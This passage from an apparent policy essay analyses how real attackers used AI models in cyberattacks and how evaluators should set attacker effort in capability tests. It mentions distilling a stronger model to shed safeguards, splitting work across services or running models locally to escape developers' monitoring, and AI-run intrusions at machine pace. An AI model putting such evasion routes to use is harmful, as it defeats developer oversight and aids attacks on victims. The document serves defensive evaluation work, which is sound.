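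This barrier may not last, because published models have been only months behind closed ones. Another way around it, according to *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), is to train a model on a stronger one's answers, which passes on some of the ability without the safeguards. If a developer then publishes the new model, anyone can misuse it. Meserole heads the Frontier Model Forum, whose members have a commercial interest in stopping rivals from copying their models, but the technical point is sound.

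Infrastructure still makes a clear difference. The group linked to Midnight Blizzard compromised at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi to reach guests connected with Ukraine. It had malware for Windows, Android and iPhones, and spent several days taking apart stolen software for a drone's vision system. The hacktivist's campaign was impressive for one person but included nothing comparable. An amateur with the same AI agent would still need to know which hotel guests mattered and have a use for the drone software.

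Human skill also matters more than discussions of AI autonomy suggest. In several of the most serious compromises Anthropic reports, a person directed every step. Irregular argues that tests focused on whether a model can carry out a whole attack alone overlook progress on difficult individual steps, when help with those steps is often all a skilled attacker needs.

An attacker's tier doesn't reliably predict how much it tolerates detection. The users of exploit_agent accepted noisy traces, while the group linked to Midnight Blizzard went to great lengths to hide. But GTG-1002, also state-sponsored, sent several requests a second at its peak, a pace no human could match. A gang that can empty a database in three hours may not care about being detected afterwards. Evaluators should therefore set the number of permitted retries by the kind of operation, not by whether the attacker is a state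 or a criminal group.

Some attackers don't fit into any tier. At least two of the operators in GTG-10007 were undergraduates. One had interned at a Chinese security company and was applying for an offensive hacking job at another. Their group targeted about 50 organisations, looked for unknown flaws and collected material that matched the interests of state intelligence. They resemble amateurs in age and probably in budget, but their training and results look much more professional.

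The attacker tiers seem to have converged in scaffolds and computing but much less in infrastructure, human skill and access to the best models. This supports giving even the lowest tier a strong public scaffold and a generous token budget in tests, and varying the model version, human help and preparation time between tiers.

### Whether criminals need advanced methods

This matters less if ordinary criminals do well enough with old methods. *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* (Sanabria, 2026) argues that they want easy money and can still get it through flaws that have been public for years. Sanabria had seen no increase in attacks on unknown flaws and suspects that real attacks are much simpler than most capture-the-flag tasks.

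Anthropic's cases mostly support this. The attackers relied on stolen credentials, phishing and unpatched devices, and the company states that no operation depended on an entirely new technique. Even exploit_agent used flaws that already had patches.

One exception is the hacktivist's WordPress exploit, which used a familiar kind of attack on an undocumented flaw. Digital Watch's *Google warns adversaries are industrialising AI-enabled cyberattacks* describes another, in which a criminal planned to use an unknown flaw against many victims. Google believes that AI helped develop the exploit, and that finding it early may have stopped the campaign. These cases show that some attackers outside government will use new flaws when AI makes them easier to find, though two cases are too few to establish a trend.

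In a review of the Cyber Weapon Index, a hacking benchmark from the consulting firm Booz Allen, Sanabria complains that it leaves out the cost of the attacks and suggests that even a five-figure price could put criminals off. The Zero Energy results have since weakened that objection, although the models in that test had no safeguards and faced no active defenders. Sanabria expects criminals to adopt AI quickly if it can do the whole job for them, so their present habits are a poor guide to what they would do with a cheaper and better model. To estimate the damage criminals are likely to do soon, evaluators should test models on many badly maintained systems with known flaws. They still need tests on hardened networks to find out when criminals could start attacking targets they now leave alone.

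### What the reports miss

The essay *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* describes developers' own logs as the most detailed source on how attackers use AI. But a developer sees only what happens on its own service. It has no logs from an attacker who downloads a model and runs it privately, and only partial logs when an attacker divides the work between several services. The hacktivist, for example, compared findings from different AI models, so Anthropic probably didn't see all of the work even in one of its best-documented cases.

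Other sources of evidence are limited too. Investigators can study a victim's systems after an attack, but they often can't tell whether the attacker used AI. Most victims keep the evidence to themselves, and the essay cites a US Justice Department finding that only 15% of cybercrime is reported to law enforcement. The most capable groups rarely discuss their methods on criminal forums. Publicly available attack tools are an incomplete guide because these groups probably have better ones.

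The gap could grow, because attackers have less reason to use a monitored service once downloadable models are about as cost-effective or safeguards become too strict. Sharing information between developers would help with attacks split across services. The Frontier Model Forum already runs a private channel for this, but the Forum has only six member companies and includes none of the main Chinese developers. The essay also suggests honeypots, decoy systems that attract attackers and record what they do. These could show how often AI agents retry and how they react to defences, even when the model runs on the attacker's own computer.

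The missing cases bias estimates of effort in two directions. Anthropic chose its most notable and novel cases, so readers could easily overestimate what a typical attacker does. They could also underestimate the most capable groups, which are probably the hardest to observe. Suppose developers detect half of all amateur operations but only 5% of those run by states. If they recorded 100 amateur operations and five state ones, the real numbers would be about 200 and 100, a ratio of two to one instead of the apparent 20 to one. Nobody knows the actual detection rates, so evaluators can't correct for them.

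A recorded case can justify raising the effort evaluators assume for a tier of attackers, but not lowering it. If a lone attacker spent a month building tools, a test for capable lone attackers should allow at least that much time. A lack of reports of a state agency fine-tuning a stolen model is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because the agency would run the model on its own computers, where outsiders are unlikely to see it. Tier-matched tests can therefore be based on more reliable evidence for amateurs and ordinary criminals than for the most capable states. Even for amateurs and ordinary criminals, evaluators can assume too little effort. The earlier illustration gave a lone criminal one day to set up an agent, far less time than the hacktivist had.
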